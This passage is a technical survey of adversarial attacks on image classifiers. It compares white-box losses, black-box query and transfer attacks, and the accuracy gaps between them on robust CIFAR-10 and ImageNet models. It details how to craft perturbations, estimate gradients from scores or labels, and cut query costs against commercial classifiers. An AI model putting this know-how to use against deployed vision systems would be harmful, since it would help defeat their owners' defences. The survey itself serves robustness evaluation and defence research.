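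Croce and Hein tested how the scale of the logits affects PGD on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images, at an L-infinity budget of 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had little effect. Rescaling the logits alone made the attack much stronger, although the model's predictions did not change.

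On the full test set, the model's clean accuracy was 81.30%. APGD with cross-entropy lowered it only to 79.67%, while APGD with a targeted version of DLR lowered it to 41.16% and AutoAttack to 40.22%. An evaluator who relied on cross-entropy would have overstated the model's robustness by almost 40 points. Atzmon and colleagues reported 43.17%, so their own evaluation had largely avoided this error.

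Across the 43 models, the choice of loss mattered more than the automatic step size. The figures below are average robust accuracies, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | CW loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

These averages include several models on which cross-entropy fails badly, so the typical difference is smaller. DLR can also fail, because it needs useful gradients from the logits, which a model with abrupt jumps in its output may not provide.

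### White-box attacks since AutoAttack

Most recent work keeps the PGD update and changes the loss. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a margin between probabilities instead of logits, defined as the largest wrong-class probability minus p_y. The gradient of this loss pushes the image both away from the correct class and towards the most likely wrong class. The paper's Probability Margin Attack (PMA) first optimizes the two probabilities separately, then their difference. On its own, PMA comes close to AutoAttack in about 3% of the running time. PMA+, which adds a targeted APGD attack, takes about 25% of AutoAttack's time and gives slightly lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models tested.

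In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits before every step. Their T-MIFPE loss divides the logits by the current gap between the top two and multiplies them by a factor chosen to keep rounding errors small. On the Atzmon model, this lowers the measured accuracy from 79.12% to 40.12%. The CW loss lowers it to 40.07%, while an untargeted attack with DLR lowers it only to 45.10%.

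On most other CIFAR-10 models, T-MIFPE gives robust accuracies about two or three points lower than cross-entropy does. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller rounding errors. That explanation is convincing for the Atzmon model but less so for models with modest logit gaps, because rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong class receives in the gradient. Running ordinary cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two effects.

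Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), which Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, divides the search into stages. The first stage lowers p_y. Each later stage tries to increase the strongest wrong class's probability, p_w, by pushing down another class, starting with the second-ranked and moving down the list. While the attack is still failing, the loss in the later stages is essentially

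(p_w − p_y) ÷ (p_w − pₙ)

where pₙ is the nth-largest probability. This resembles DLR with probabilities in place of logits. A 100-step run consists of two cycles of five stages, with ten steps in each stage.

Against a CIFAR-10 model trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training, SDM succeeded on 54.43% of images and APGD on 49.37%. However, C&W reached 53.70%, so most of SDM's lead over APGD could come from using a better loss rather than from the stages. Liu and colleagues also chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps using some of the models they report results for, which may favour SDM. SDM's advantage also depends on the budget, since APGD was slightly stronger at 16/255 and above on their standard adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model.

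| Attack | Robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack | Models |
|---|---|---|
| PMA | From 0.03 points lower to 0.37 points higher | 29 leading models on three datasets |
| PMA+ | 0.02 to 0.15 points lower | The same 29 models |
| T-MIFPE | 0.05 to 0.36 points higher on 14 models, 7.29 points higher on one | 15 CIFAR-10 models, L-infinity |
| SDM | 0.25 points higher on average | Eight models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
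| AutoAttack with SDM in place of APGD | 0.41 points lower on average | The same eight models |

The SDM figures are based on the assumption that Liu and colleagues count images misclassified before the attack as successes, as their ImageNet results suggest. If so, a rise in the success rate means an equal fall in robust accuracy.

SDM and PMA therefore save a lot of time but lower measured accuracy only slightly. Even when Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks on ten leading CIFAR-10 models, measured accuracy was at most 0.99 points below AutoAttack's, and less than 0.2 points below for nine of the ten. This makes a large remaining error less likely for these models but does not rule one out, because the attacks follow similar gradients and may miss the same perturbations.

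### What a loss curve can diagnose

An evaluator can plot the loss after each PGD step to check whether the attack is working. A curve that stays flat from the start suggests a problem such as the vanishing gradient described above, while one still rising at the last step suggests that the run was too short. A curve that rises and then levels off is harder to interpret, because the search may be stuck below the maximum loss. In Croce and Hein's tests, fixed-step PGD levelled off at a lower loss than APGD reached on the same models.

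Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, examined whether such curves show how robust a model is. The experiment used three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. One was trained normally and two were trained adversarially, with L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule attacked each network with 20-step PGD and recorded the loss at every step for 3,000 images that the network had classified correctly.

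| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The loss rose quickly for the ordinary model and slowly for the other two, whose curves were nearly the same. Those two models' average final losses were 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracy at 0.2 differed by almost 60 points. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a model is.

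However, Durgule recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two models' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar curves are unsurprising. The experiment shows that a loss curve at one budget can be a poor guide to robustness at a larger one, but not that models with similar curves have very different accuracies at the same budget.

Durgule found that the step at which each image was first misclassified separated the models more clearly. Most images failed immediately on the ordinary model, while many survived all 20 steps on the model trained at 0.2. Unlike an average loss, this measure records actual errors. However, it was also taken at the 0.1 budget, where the accuracies imply that about 85% of the correctly classified images survive on one adversarially trained model and 89% on the other. Any large difference between those two models must therefore come from when the remaining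 images fail. An evaluator would have to run the attack at 0.2 to learn how either model behaves at that budget.

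## How black-box attacks work: queries and transfer

A black-box attacker can't run a backward pass on the target model to get the gradient of the loss. The attacker can instead estimate the gradient from the target's outputs, search without gradients, or compute gradients on a surrogate model.

### Measuring slopes with scores

If the target returns scores, the attacker can measure one slope by nudging one value up and down and comparing the results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on this finite-difference estimate:

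ĝⱼ = (f(x + h·eⱼ) − f(x − h·eⱼ)) ÷ 2h

Here eⱼ is 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere, and h is a small step (0.0001 in the experiments). For an untargeted attack, f is the log-probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable other class, and the attacker tries to lower it. A confident model puts nearly all the probability on one class, so f uses logarithms to make small changes in the other classes' probabilities easier to detect.

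The earlier three-value classifier has the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.5, and with two classes, f equals s. At the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) with h = 0.01, raising x₁ by h gives a score of 0.22 and lowering it by h gives 0.18, so the slope is 0.04 ÷ 0.02 = 2. Four more queries give the other two slopes, −3 and 1, so the attacker gets the exact gradient without seeing the weights.

The gradient estimate takes two queries per input value, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries for a 3,072-value image, and a 100-step attack takes 614,400. A single gradient requires 536,406 queries for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 299 × 299 colour inputs.

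ZOO saves queries by estimating only part of the gradient at a time. It picks 128 pixel values at random, uses 256 queries to estimate the slope of the loss with respect to each, updates only those values and repeats. On large images, it first searches for a 32 × 32 perturbation and stretches it to full size, which leaves 3,072 numbers to find instead of 268,203. For difficult images, it moves on to finer grids and spends more queries on the regions where the perturbation has already changed most.

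On a CIFAR-10 model, untargeted ZOO succeeded on every image with an average L2 perturbation of 0.200, against 0.180 for the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack. On Inception-v3, it succeeded on 88.9% of images, against 100% for the white-box attack, and its perturbations were about three times as large. Chen, Zhang and colleagues stopped each Inception-v3 run after 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries. A harder, targeted attack took 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries, to make the model classify an image of a bagel as a "grand piano". Finite differences can thus come close to white-box results on small images, but they require more queries than most attackers could make.

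### Measuring slopes along random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, moved all the values at once. Their attack uses natural evolution strategies (NES), a method for optimising a function without its gradient:

ĝ = (1 ÷ 2nσ) · Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ, with the sum over i = 1, …, n

Each uᵢ is a random direction whose entries come from a normal distribution, σ sets the distance moved along it, and F is the probability of the class the attacker wants. The formula adds some of uᵢ to the estimate ĝ if F is higher on the forward side than on the backward side, and subtracts some if F is lower. The attacker then runs projected gradient descent with ĝ in place of the true gradient.

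The attacker chooses the number of directions, n. With 25 directions, each estimate takes 50 queries, so 10,000 queries are enough for 200 steps. Coordinate-wise estimation would take 6,144 queries per step and run out during the second step.

The estimate that uses fewer queries is much less accurate. The cosine of the angle between ĝ and the true gradient measures its accuracy, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. When F is nearly linear around x, the cosine is about √(n ÷ (n + d)) for n directions and an image with d values. For 25 directions and 3,072 values, it is only about 0.09. NES still works because the errors are random and tend to cancel over many steps, while the small part that follows the gradient adds up.

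Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and varied what the model returned.

| Model returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the model returns only its top class, the target class is normally missing from the output, so the attack has no target probability to increase. It therefore starts from an image of the target class and gradually changes it towards the original image, while keeping the target class on top. If the model returns no probabilities either, the attack computes its own score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the target class stays on top, which takes many queries per score. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial classifier that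 charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that price, the median attack costs about $28 when the model returns all its probabilities and about $6,500 when it returns only labels.

### Searching without slopes: Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) makes random changes to the input instead of estimating gradients. It keeps a change if the model's margin for the correct class shrinks and discards it otherwise. Each trial uses one query.

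The L-infinity version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift red, green and blue by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour, choose +ε or −ε and apply that shift to the whole square.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if the correct class's lead over its strongest rival has fallen.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model errs or the queries run out.

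On a 224 × 224 image with the standard settings, the first squares are 50 pixels wide and the last ones are 3. The attack keeps nearly every value of the perturbation at the limit of the budget, because successful L-infinity perturbations usually have this form. Squares suit attacks on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small square filters. A square fully covers more filter positions than any other shape with the same number of pixels.

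Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, at a budget of 0.05. The attack took 401 queries on average when it changed scattered pixels independently, and 73 when it changed squares of uniform colour. Starting from the stripes instead of a random start cut the median from 26 queries to 11. On another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images.

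With a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception-v3 and on almost none for the other two networks. AutoAttack includes it as its black-box attack because it does not use gradients and so cannot be misled by them. How it compares with white-box attacks varies by dataset.

### Walking along the boundary with labels

When an attacker sees only the model's labels, queries are informative only near a boundary between classes, where a small change to the input can flip the label. Label-only attacks therefore start with a large perturbation that already fools the model and then shrink it.

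*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack. It starts from random noise that the model does not assign to the correct class, or from an image of the target class if the attack is targeted. In each iteration, it moves sideways in a random direction, staying at the same distance from the original image, and then moves slightly towards the original. It keeps the move only if the model still misclassifies the image. If far fewer than half of the sideways moves succeed, the attack shortens them, because the boundary is too curved for moves of that size.

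The Boundary Attack found perturbations on ResNet-50 about as small as those of the best gradient-based attacks of the time. It used 1.2 million predictions per image, while the Carlini-Wagner attack used 16,000 predictions and 16,000 backward passes. Brendel and colleagues point out that the perturbation becomes nearly invisible long before the search converges.

Much of this cost comes from throwing away failed moves. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the failures too. Each round of HopSkipJump has three parts:

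1. Search along the line between the perturbed image and the original, halving the interval each time, until the image lies just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Add B small random perturbations to this image and query each result. Score a direction +1 if the model errs and −1 if it does not, multiply each direction by its score, and average. The average points approximately away from the boundary, into the region where the model errs.
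3. Step in that direction. Start with a step of d ÷ √t, where d is the distance to the original and t is the number of the round, and halve it until the model errs at the new point.

The second part resembles NES but uses a yes-or-no answer instead of a score. It works only near the boundary, where about half of the random perturbations fall on each side, because further away the model would give them all the same label. The attack uses 100 perturbations in the first round and 100√t in round t, so its estimates become more accurate as it approaches the original image.

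Later attacks need even fewer queries. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) reports that SurFree can fool a classifier with 500 or fewer.

### What a query limit does to measured success

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright ran their attack and the Boundary Attack with three different query limits. The figures below are median L-infinity perturbations on ResNet models, converted to units of 1/255.

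| Task | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 32 | 27 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | HopSkipJump | 34 | 7 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 97 | 74 | 10 |
| ImageNet, targeted | HopSkipJump | 84 | 56 | 23 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 157 | 152 | 83 |

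At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255, the untargeted Boundary Attack fails on most images with 1,000 or 5,000 queries but succeeds on most with 20,000. HopSkipJump succeeds on about 70% with only 1,000. The model is the same in each case, so the differences come entirely from the attack and its query limit.

The success rate of the NES attack also depends on the query limit. Ilyas and colleagues allowed up to a million queries per image when the model returned every probability, and the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time. The median number of queries was 11,550, so a limit of 10,000 would have put the success rate below 50%. Raising the limit can't lower the success rate of an attack that stops when it succeeds, so the model's accuracy measured at one limit is an upper bound on its accuracy at higher limits. A plot of success rate against number of queries is therefore more informative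 than a single rate.

Average query counts can also be misleading, because researchers usually compute them over successful attacks only. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the L2 version of Square Attack with SimBA-DCT, which tries one fixed pattern at a time, on Inception-v3. SimBA-DCT averaged fewer queries, 651 against 1,100, but it failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on only 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included many difficult images that SimBA-DCT's left out. On the images where these two attacks and a third all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT 647.

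These query counts matter in practice because deployed services limit how fast an attacker can send requests. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen, Jordan and Wainwright wrote. At that rate, 1.2 million queries take about 11 hours and 73 take less than three seconds.

### Training a surrogate

If no suitable surrogate is available to download, a transfer attacker can train one by using the target as a teacher. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this without a labelled training set:

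1. Collect a small set of inputs and ask the target to label them.
2. Train the surrogate on these labels.
3. For each input, use the surrogate's gradients to find the direction in which its output for the assigned label changes fastest, and create a new input a small step in that direction.
4. Ask the target to label the new inputs, add them to the set and train again.

The third step directs queries to places where the surrogate's output changes, which helps the surrogate copy the target's boundaries. If every input produces one new input per round, 150 images grow to 4,800 after five rounds. After these queries, the attacker can use the surrogate to attack any number of images without querying the target again.

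Only the surrogate has to be differentiable, so the method also works against targets without gradients, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

Copying a target is harder when its images are more varied. Brendel and colleagues noted in 2017 that nobody had shown copying to work on datasets as complex as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used it as a baseline for ZOO, starting from 150 images. Carlini-Wagner attacks on the resulting surrogates transferred to the target for 33.3% of MNIST images and 25.3% of CIFAR-10 images, while ZOO succeeded on all of them. The surrogates had the target's architecture but very little training data, so the comparison is better evidence about poorly trained surrogates than about transfer in general.

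### Why perturbations carry over

Two models trained for the same task often respond to similar features, so their losses tend to rise in partly similar directions. A first-order approximation shows how much similarity an attacker needs. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss changes by about δ · ∇L_T, where ∇L_T is the target's gradient with respect to the input. Under an L2 budget, an attacker who has only the surrogate's gradient ∇L_S moves a distance ε along it:

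δ = ε · ∇L_S ÷ ‖∇L_S‖₂

Substituting this into the first expression gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖∇L_T‖₂ · cos(∇L_S, ∇L_T)

A white-box attacker moves along ∇L_T itself, for which the cosine is 1, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that the transferred attack achieves.

Suppose ε is 0.5, the target's gradient has length 4 and the cosine is 0.3. The white-box attack raises the loss by 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the transfer attack raises it by 0.6. To match the white-box attack, the transfer attacker would need a budget of 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.67. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.018, about 17 times smaller than the transfer attack's, and would change the loss by less than 0.04.

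The success rate depends on how much the loss must rise before the model misclassifies each test image, so it is not necessarily 30%. Both attacks succeed on an image that needs a rise of 0.5, but only the white-box attack succeeds on one that needs a rise of 1.

Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. The target's total slope is the sum of the absolute values of its gradient over all input values. The fraction of the white-box effect that the attack keeps is the share of this total where the two models' signs agree, minus the share where they disagree. If they agree on 65% of the total, the attack keeps 65% − 35% = 30% of the white-box effect. Both calculations describe one small step. Over many steps, the two models' gradients change and may become less similar.

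*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis et al., 2019) analysed transfer in this way and identified three factors. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, summarise them as the size of the target's input gradients, the alignment between the two models' gradients, and the variance of the loss that the attacker optimises. The first two appear directly in the formula. The third concerns how much the surrogate depends on chance details of its training, and a perturbation that exploits those details is unlikely to work on another model.

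Demontis and colleagues found that model complexity tends to make a target more vulnerable and a surrogate less effective. A complex target, such as one trained with little penalty on large weights, tends to have larger input gradients, so the same perturbation does more damage. A simpler surrogate tends to have a smoother and more stable loss, which makes its perturbations transfer better. An evaluator who picks the largest available surrogate may therefore underestimate the risk.

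A model's architecture only partly predicts which other models its perturbations will transfer to. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested every pairing of 12 ImageNet models from four families. ResNet and ConvNeXt use convolutions, while ViT and Swin use attention, which lets distant parts of an image interact directly. Perturbations transferred fairly well within each family. Between families, ResNet perturbations transferred best to ConvNeXt, the other convolutional family, but transfer was also high between ConvNeXt and Swin, which don't share a mechanism.

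Zheng and colleagues propose measuring how much the perturbations that fool one model differ from those that fool the other. This divergence closely matched the transfer rates, but it nearly restates them. Calculating it also requires generating perturbations for the target model, which a developer can do for their own model but an attacker without queries can't.

### Raising the transfer rate

An attack that fits its surrogate too closely transfers badly, much as a model that memorises its training data does badly on new data. Most methods for improving transfer are designed to keep the parts of the gradient that other models are likely to share.

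Momentum does this across steps. MI-FGSM, the transfer attack in the earlier table of access levels, adds up past gradients before it takes the sign:

g ← μ · g + ∇L_S ÷ ‖∇L_S‖₁
x ← P(x + α · sign(g))

Here μ sets how much of the running total each step keeps, and P is the projection onto the budget. With μ = 1, a pixel value that contributes +1, −1, +1 and −1 over four steps has a total of 0, while one that contributes +0.3 each time has a total of 1.2, so the smaller but consistent slope decides the perturbation.

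Too much accumulated momentum can also reduce transfer. Zheng and colleagues found that several momentum-based attacks transferred less well when run for more iterations. Yet MIDI-FGSM, which also uses momentum, became much stronger when Suya and colleagues ran it for longer. The two results can both hold because MIDI-FGSM also transforms its inputs, and Suya and colleagues tested it as a targeted attack. Together, the results show that no single iteration count suits every transfer attack.

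Input-transformation attacks vary the image while computing the perturbation. DI2-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image before some of the gradient computations, so the perturbation has to work on many versions of it. SIA, a newer attack, applies several transformations within one image. Other methods target the surrogate's internal features instead of its final output, on the theory that models have more of these features in common. Others retrain the surrogate so that perturbations computed on it transfer better.

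An attacker can also average the gradients or outputs of several surrogates. The cosine formula shows why this helps. Suppose each surrogate's gradient has length 1, a cosine of 0.3 with the target's gradient and a cosine of 0.3 with every other surrogate's. The average of K such gradients then has a cosine with the target of

0.3 ÷ √((1 + 0.3(K − 1)) ÷ K)

| Surrogates | Cosine with the target |
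|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | 0.55 |

Averaging across surrogates cancels the effects specific to each one. The first few surrogates added help most, and ten copies of the same surrogate would help no more than one.

### Combining surrogates with queries

Surrogates and queries make up for each other's weaknesses. By the approximation above, NES needs about 600 queries per step to reach a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the target's gradient on a 3,072-value image, while using a surrogate with that alignment requires no queries. But a surrogate's error is systematic, so repeating the step does not remove it, and only querying the target can reveal it.

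Suya and colleagues divide hybrid attacks, which use both surrogates and queries, by which of the two supports the other. In some, surrogates guide the queries, either by supplying a better starting point, as in Hybrid-Square, or by narrowing the search, as in TREMBA. TREMBA trains a network on a surrogate to turn a short list of numbers into a perturbation, and then uses NES with the target's scores to adjust the list. NES is much more accurate there because it has fewer numbers to adjust.

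Other hybrids use queries to improve the surrogates. BASES computes a perturbation on a weighted combination of surrogates, sends the perturbed image to the target and uses the returned score to change the weights. With ten surrogates, it searches over ten weights, whatever the size of the image. It can succeed in very few queries if some combination of the surrogates resembles the target near that image, but changing the weights cannot help much if none does.

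Query counts understate the computation that hybrid attacks need. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that these counts leave out the training of surrogate models, which takes considerable computation for ImageNet. The objection is weaker when an attacker can download trained models, but it still applies to targets with unusual classes or private data.

### The findings of BlackboxBench

Zheng and colleagues put 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks into one code base and ran 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each evaluation pits one attack against one model in one setting. The best overall attacks were:

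| Access to the target | Best attack | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | CISA | Uses a surrogate to approximate the gradient |
| Scores | MCG | Uses what transfers between images and between models to guide queries |
| No queries, untargeted | SIA | Applies varied transformations within one image |
| No queries, targeted | Bayesian Attack | Samples many versions of a retrained surrogate |

The two best query attacks both use surrogates. Until 2022, most new score-based attacks either raised the success rate or reduced the number of queries. The hybrids, which combine queries with surrogates, did both and stayed effective at very small perturbation budgets. Square Attack was still the best score-based attack among those that search at random without a surrogate. As in the comparison with ODS-RGF, the ranking does not show that MCG's search would be better than Square Attack's if both used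 the same surrogates.

Transfer attacks often worked better in pairs. Zheng and colleagues tried 98 combinations of 15 attacks, and those that included SIA succeeded 75.1% of the time on average. The best pair, SIA with an ensemble that combines the surrogates' logits, reached 78.5%. Some of this gain may come from the extra surrogate models that an ensemble uses.

Most evaluations on ImageNet use only one image from each of the 1,000 classes. Zheng and colleagues drew five such sets at random, and the attacks ranked the same on each. But individual images varied greatly in how hard they were to attack. For some, every query attack failed or needed thousands of queries. Plots of the models' decisions around these images suggest that they lie far from any decision boundary.

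ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 generally took more queries per successful attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to smoother, less fragmented boundaries and call the newer models more robust on this basis. But their transfer tests also included white-box attacks, in which each surrogate was tested on its own adversarial examples, and no ordinarily trained model from these families resisted them. A model can therefore take many queries to attack and still have a robust accuracy close to zero. These results don't establish the size of the gap between white-box and black-box results for adversarially trained models.

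### Estimating the risk from unknown surrogates

A developer who tests for transfer attacks does not know which surrogate an attacker will use, and cannot try them all. In November 2025, Cox and Bunzel proposed testing a small set of surrogates chosen to be as varied as possible. They use centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar two networks are. CKA takes both networks' internal activations on the same images and computes, for each network, how similar the activations are for every pair of images. It then compares the two sets of similarities and returns a number from 0 to 1.

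Cox and Bunzel recommend using more than two surrogates, and preferably at least five, including at least one very similar to the target and one very different. Because most pairs of convolutional networks have a CKA between 0.32 and 0.57, Cox and Bunzel suggest cut-offs of about 0.55 for "similar" and 0.35 for "different". The developer would attack the target from each surrogate and fit a regression to the results to estimate the overall risk.

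The dissimilar surrogates are meant to find perturbations that the similar ones miss. This is a sensible precaution because architecture predicted transfer poorly in BlackboxBench. CKA also has the advantage of comparing what networks compute instead of how they are built. But Cox and Bunzel report no experiments, so it is unknown whether surrogates chosen this way find more weaknesses than the same number chosen at random. A regression on five points would also leave wide uncertainty. Until someone tests the method, the lowest accuracy under any of the surrogates is the safer figure to report.

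## How much less accuracy falls under black-box attacks

The cleanest way to measure the gap between white-box and black-box attacks is to fix the target model and attack method and change only the model the attacker uses to compute the perturbation.

### One target, attacked from three models

Mądry and colleagues made this comparison in 2017 on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. They computed perturbations of up to 8/255 on the network itself, on a copy adversarially trained from different random starting weights, and on a copy with ordinary training. The table shows the original network's accuracy under each attack.

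| Model used to compute the perturbation | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD with CW loss, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 56.1% | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| Adversarially trained copy | 67.0% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| Normally trained copy | 85.6% | 86.0% | Not tested |

Seven-step PGD lowered the network's accuracy by 37.3 points when the attacker computed the perturbations using the network's own weights, by 23.1 points using the adversarially trained copy, and by 1.3 points using the normally trained copy. An evaluator who ran only the last of these attacks would have measured a robust accuracy of 86%.

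The attack using the CW loss lowered accuracy slightly more than seven-step PGD when run directly on the target, but much less when its examples were transferred from a surrogate. The strongest white-box attack is therefore not always the strongest transfer attack, perhaps because its examples fit the surrogate too closely.

On MNIST, the target model's clean accuracy was 98.8%. With a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the strongest white-box attack, 100 steps of PGD from each of 20 starting points, reduced accuracy to 89.3%. The same attack computed on an adversarially trained copy reduced the target's accuracy only to 95.7%. A single FGSM step computed on the target itself reduced it to 95.6%, so one gradient from the real weights lowered accuracy about as much as up to 2,000 gradients from the copy.

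### How much depends on the surrogate's training

Two later papers allow the same comparison on CIFAR-10. In *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, Wang and Yu (2019) trained a classifier jointly with a second network that generates perturbations, and used a PGD-trained model as a baseline. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a model when perturbing an image changes its prediction. The table gives accuracies under PGD, with budgets of about 8/255 and the same number of steps within each row.

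| Target | Clean | White-box | From an adversarially trained surrogate | From a normally trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD-trained, Wang and Yu | 75.3% | 41.2% | 55.7% | 74.2% |
| TRADES, Zhang and colleagues | 88.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% | 87.6% |

Dividing the drop in accuracy under each transfer attack by the white-box drop gives the share of the white-box effect that transfers. The shares are 62%, 57% and 47% when the surrogate is adversarially trained, and all about 3% when it is normally trained. The TRADES model's share may be the lowest, at 47%, because its surrogate used a different kind of adversarial training, while the other two surrogates were copies trained in the same way as their targets.

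Black-box attacks on a normally trained network are stronger when the surrogate is also normally trained. White-box PGD left the normally trained network of Mądry and colleagues with 4.1% accuracy. Perturbations from a normally trained copy left it with 0.0%, so the gap disappeared, while perturbations from an adversarially trained copy left it with 79.7%. In Wang and Yu's experiments, accuracy was 1.3% under the white-box attack, 22.9% with a normally trained surrogate and 75.1% with an adversarially trained one, so some gap remained even with a matching surrogate.

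Wang and Yu suggest that keeping the training method secret could help defend against transfer attacks, but their results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, limit that advice. Attacks made with the PGD-trained surrogate were the most effective against every model, including the one they trained with a perturbation generator. That model kept 81.7% accuracy against attacks made with a copy of itself and 57.5% against attacks made with the PGD-trained surrogate. An attacker who doesn't know how the defender trained the target can try several surrogates.

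### Black-box attacks on robust ImageNet models

Djilani and colleagues ran a much wider set of black-box attacks on ImageNet models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Earlier papers had mostly tested transfer attacks on undefended models with large perturbation budgets. This study used the leaderboard's budget of 4/255 and ran untargeted attacks on 5,000 images.

The first experiment covered 13 attacks. Nine only transfer perturbations, all from one normally trained network. Square Attack and SignFlip only query the target, up to 1,000 times per image. BASES and TREMBA combine queries with normally trained surrogates, ten for BASES and four for TREMBA. Later experiments added a fourteenth attack, SGM, which favours gradients that flow through skip connections, the shortcuts that let a signal bypass some layers.

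The table gives success rates for some of these attacks on three targets: a standard ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with simple adversarial training, and Swin-L, a large attention-based model that ranked first on the leaderboard when the study began. LGV retrains its surrogate for a few rounds and attacks 40 versions of the weights collected during retraining. UAP computes a single perturbation for all images.

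| Attack | Access to the target | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Weights | Not given | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Square Attack | Scores | Above 40% | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | Labels | Not above 40% | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| TREMBA | Scores, with surrogates | 89.56% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| BASES | Scores, with surrogates | 81.08% | 2.83% | 1.26% |
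| LGV | None | 90.11% | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| DI-FGSM | None | 71.31% | 2.20% | 0.85% |
| MI-FGSM | None | 57.77% | 1.68% | 0.56% |
| UAP | None | 8.89% | 1.02% | 0.21% |

Simple adversarial training cut LGV's success rate from 90% to 3%, yet AutoAttack still succeeded on 44% of images. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, Square Attack succeeded about 37% as often as AutoAttack, and LGV about 7% as often. On Swin-L, these ratios were 33% and 4%.

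More computation would probably narrow the gap for some of these attacks. Square Attack had 1,000 queries, a tenth of what its developers allowed. Quadrupling TREMBA's search raised its success rate on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 3.56% to 5.24%. At 16/255, doubling its queries raised the rate from 32.67% to 37.79%. Djilani and colleagues call the effect of extra queries negligible, which fits the results for BASES but not for TREMBA. Pure transfer attacks seemed to have reached their limit. At 16/255, five times as many iterations raised LGV's success rate only from 15.16% to 16.39%.

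Several figures in the study need care, because the text sometimes compares results from different settings:

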